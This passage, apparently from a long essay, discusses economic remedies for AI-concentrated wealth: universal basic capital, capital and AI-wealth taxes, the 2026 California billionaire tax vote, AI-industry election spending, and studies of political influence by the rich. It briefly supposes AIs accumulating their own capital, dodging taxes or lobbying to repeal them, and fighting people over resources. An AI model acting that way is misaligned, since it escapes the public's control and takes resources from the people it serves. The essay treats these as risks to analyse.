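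The researchers conclude that governments should target physical capital. Governments could tax it to give everyone a basic income, or give everyone a share of the capital itself, which the researchers call universal basic capital. If nearly all income comes from capital, the two policies can in theory have the same effect. Suppose one person owns 100 times the average amount of capital and another owns none. If the government takes half of all capital income and divides it equally, the first person ends up with 50.5 times the average income and the second with half the average. They would end up with the same incomes if the government instead took half of everyone's capital and divided that equally.

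Each policy needs different things to go right:

| Remedy | What it needs to work |
|---|---|
| Capital tax with a basic income | Owners who can't hide capital or move it abroad, and payments that rise with capital income |
| Universal basic capital | A way to choose assets that will do well, and shares that people can't sell or accumulate |
| Tradable permits for robots and chips | Close monitoring of where companies build them |
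| Land or energy tax | A large rise in the share of income that goes to natural resources |
| Consumption tax | Most output going to human consumption |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Software that keeps earning a large share of income |

Payments have to grow because a fixed sum would soon become trivial. If a basic income began at 15% of average income and the economy grew by 30% a year, the payment would be worth about 1% of average income after ten years. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against raising it. Income from universal basic capital would grow automatically, but it would take longer to become useful, so it couldn't replace people's wages if they lost them within six months.

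Imas prefers ownership partly because he fears what officials could do to people who depended on them for a monthly cheque. Shares would give people property rights. But Growiec and colleagues want to stop people from selling their shares, since otherwise a few buyers could end up with most of them. People who couldn't sell would depend on whoever ran the scheme, so their shares would be more like a government payment than Imas suggests.

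Choosing the assets is also hard. Patel asked what would happen if a government gave everyone shares in Anthropic and some unknown robotics company earned the profits instead. A broad fund would reduce this risk if the successful companies were publicly traded. Trammell is fairly optimistic, because privately held companies make up well under 20% of the total value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. A country with no AI industry could buy such a fund abroad, and he thinks poor countries should start soon.

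None of this helps people catch up with AIs unless the government can also tax what AIs own. A consumption tax would collect nothing from AIs that reinvested everything they earned. In one of the researchers' scenarios, AIs respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. Incomes may then become more equal among people, while most of the growth goes to AIs. The researchers warn that people and AIs might eventually fight over energy, land or minerals.

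A tax on AI-owned capital could stop the human share from falling. Suppose AI-owned wealth would otherwise grow *G* percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and a government takes *τ* percent of it each year and gives the money to people, who save it. The human share then settles at

$$s_H = \frac{\tau}{G}$$

With the ten-point gap in the opening example, a 5% tax would hold the human share at half, and a 1% tax would hold it at a tenth. The tax would work because it would raise more relative to human wealth as AIs got richer. It would fail if AIs could move their assets where the government couldn't tax them, or persuade the government to repeal it.

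### What money buys and what votes keep

Human billionaires recently fought a similar tax. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than a billion dollars. About 80 donors gave over $333 million to the main committee against it, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, whose fortune is about $260 billion, gave $102 million, less than 1% of what the tax would take from a fortune that size. The campaign's organisers knew voters had little sympathy for billionaires, so their advertisements featured emergency workers and local groups instead.

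Opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax outspent supporters by ten to one, and 52% of voters rejected it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, which only another public vote can undo. Money wasn't the only reason the tax failed, since Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed it. In the same election, Washington voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above a million dollars, and Colorado voters approved higher taxes on large incomes.

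The rich can also avoid a wealth tax by moving. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford study which found that billionaires who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. The study estimated that the tax might raise only $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters expected. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax, arguing that California had attracted more venture funding since it was announced. An AI system could probably move its software even more easily than a billionaire can move, but it couldn't move its land or power stations.

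People with stakes in AI spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival Public First favours stricter rules and got half its money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a primary there. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost.

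All of this money came from people, but it shows how small political spending is compared with wealth. The largest sum NDTV Profit mentions is Elon Musk's, at more than $445 million. AIs that owned a thousandth of American household wealth could match it with about 0.25% of their assets. AIs that controlled companies or had willing human allies could therefore become major political spenders long before they owned half of everything.

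Campaign spending shows how rich people try to influence governments, but not whether they succeed. In 2005 the political scientist Martin Gilens found that American policy was almost unrelated to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this result came from the statistical mistake of looking only at policies on which income groups disagreed, which mixed two kinds of case.

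Invented numbers can show the problem:

| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 40% | 20% |
| The affluent | 60% | 30% |
| The poor | 60% | 10% |
| The poor | 80% | 20% |

An extra 20 points of support among the poor raises the policy's chance of passing by 10 points, whichever group likes it more. But if a researcher combines the cases, the average chance is 20% at every level of support among the poor, so their views seem not to matter.

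The affluent still have an advantage in this example, because a policy that 60% of the poor support passes three times as often when the affluent like it more. Enns finds this kind of advantage in the real data, but says in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026) that it is different from a government that ignores everyone else. In a future where people hold a small share of wealth, they could likewise be at a disadvantage and still get some of what they want.

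Other research supports a moderate advantage for the rich. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard's review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, found that policy matched the wishes of the rich more closely overall, but the results varied widely. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* mentions studies that found no advantage, and one where the middle class did best on redistribution. Evidence from several countries in *Rich have a slight edge* also shows that policies the rich support are more likely to become law.

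These studies compare ordinary people with the comfortably off, so they can't show how much political influence enormous fortunes bring. In the American data that Enns discusses, "affluent" means around the 90th percentile of income. Membership in the richest donors' political networks can require annual gifts larger than such a family's entire income. If AIs or a few people owned most wealth, they would resemble those donors much more than the affluent families.

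People's votes still count equally when they become relatively poorer, and enough votes can still change taxes, property law and the legal status of AIs. But many people don't vote. *Political inequality* (2023) describes a growing gap in turnout between rich and poor, and suggests that poor people increasingly feel they have little to gain from voting. They may be right. In *(When) Do Parties Affect Economic Inequality?*, Haselmayer and Horn examined 393 statistical findings and found that research is divided, but leans towards the view that inequality doesn't depend on which party governs. Votes also protect people only if governments obey the results, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that governments will have less reason to do so once they no longer need people's work.
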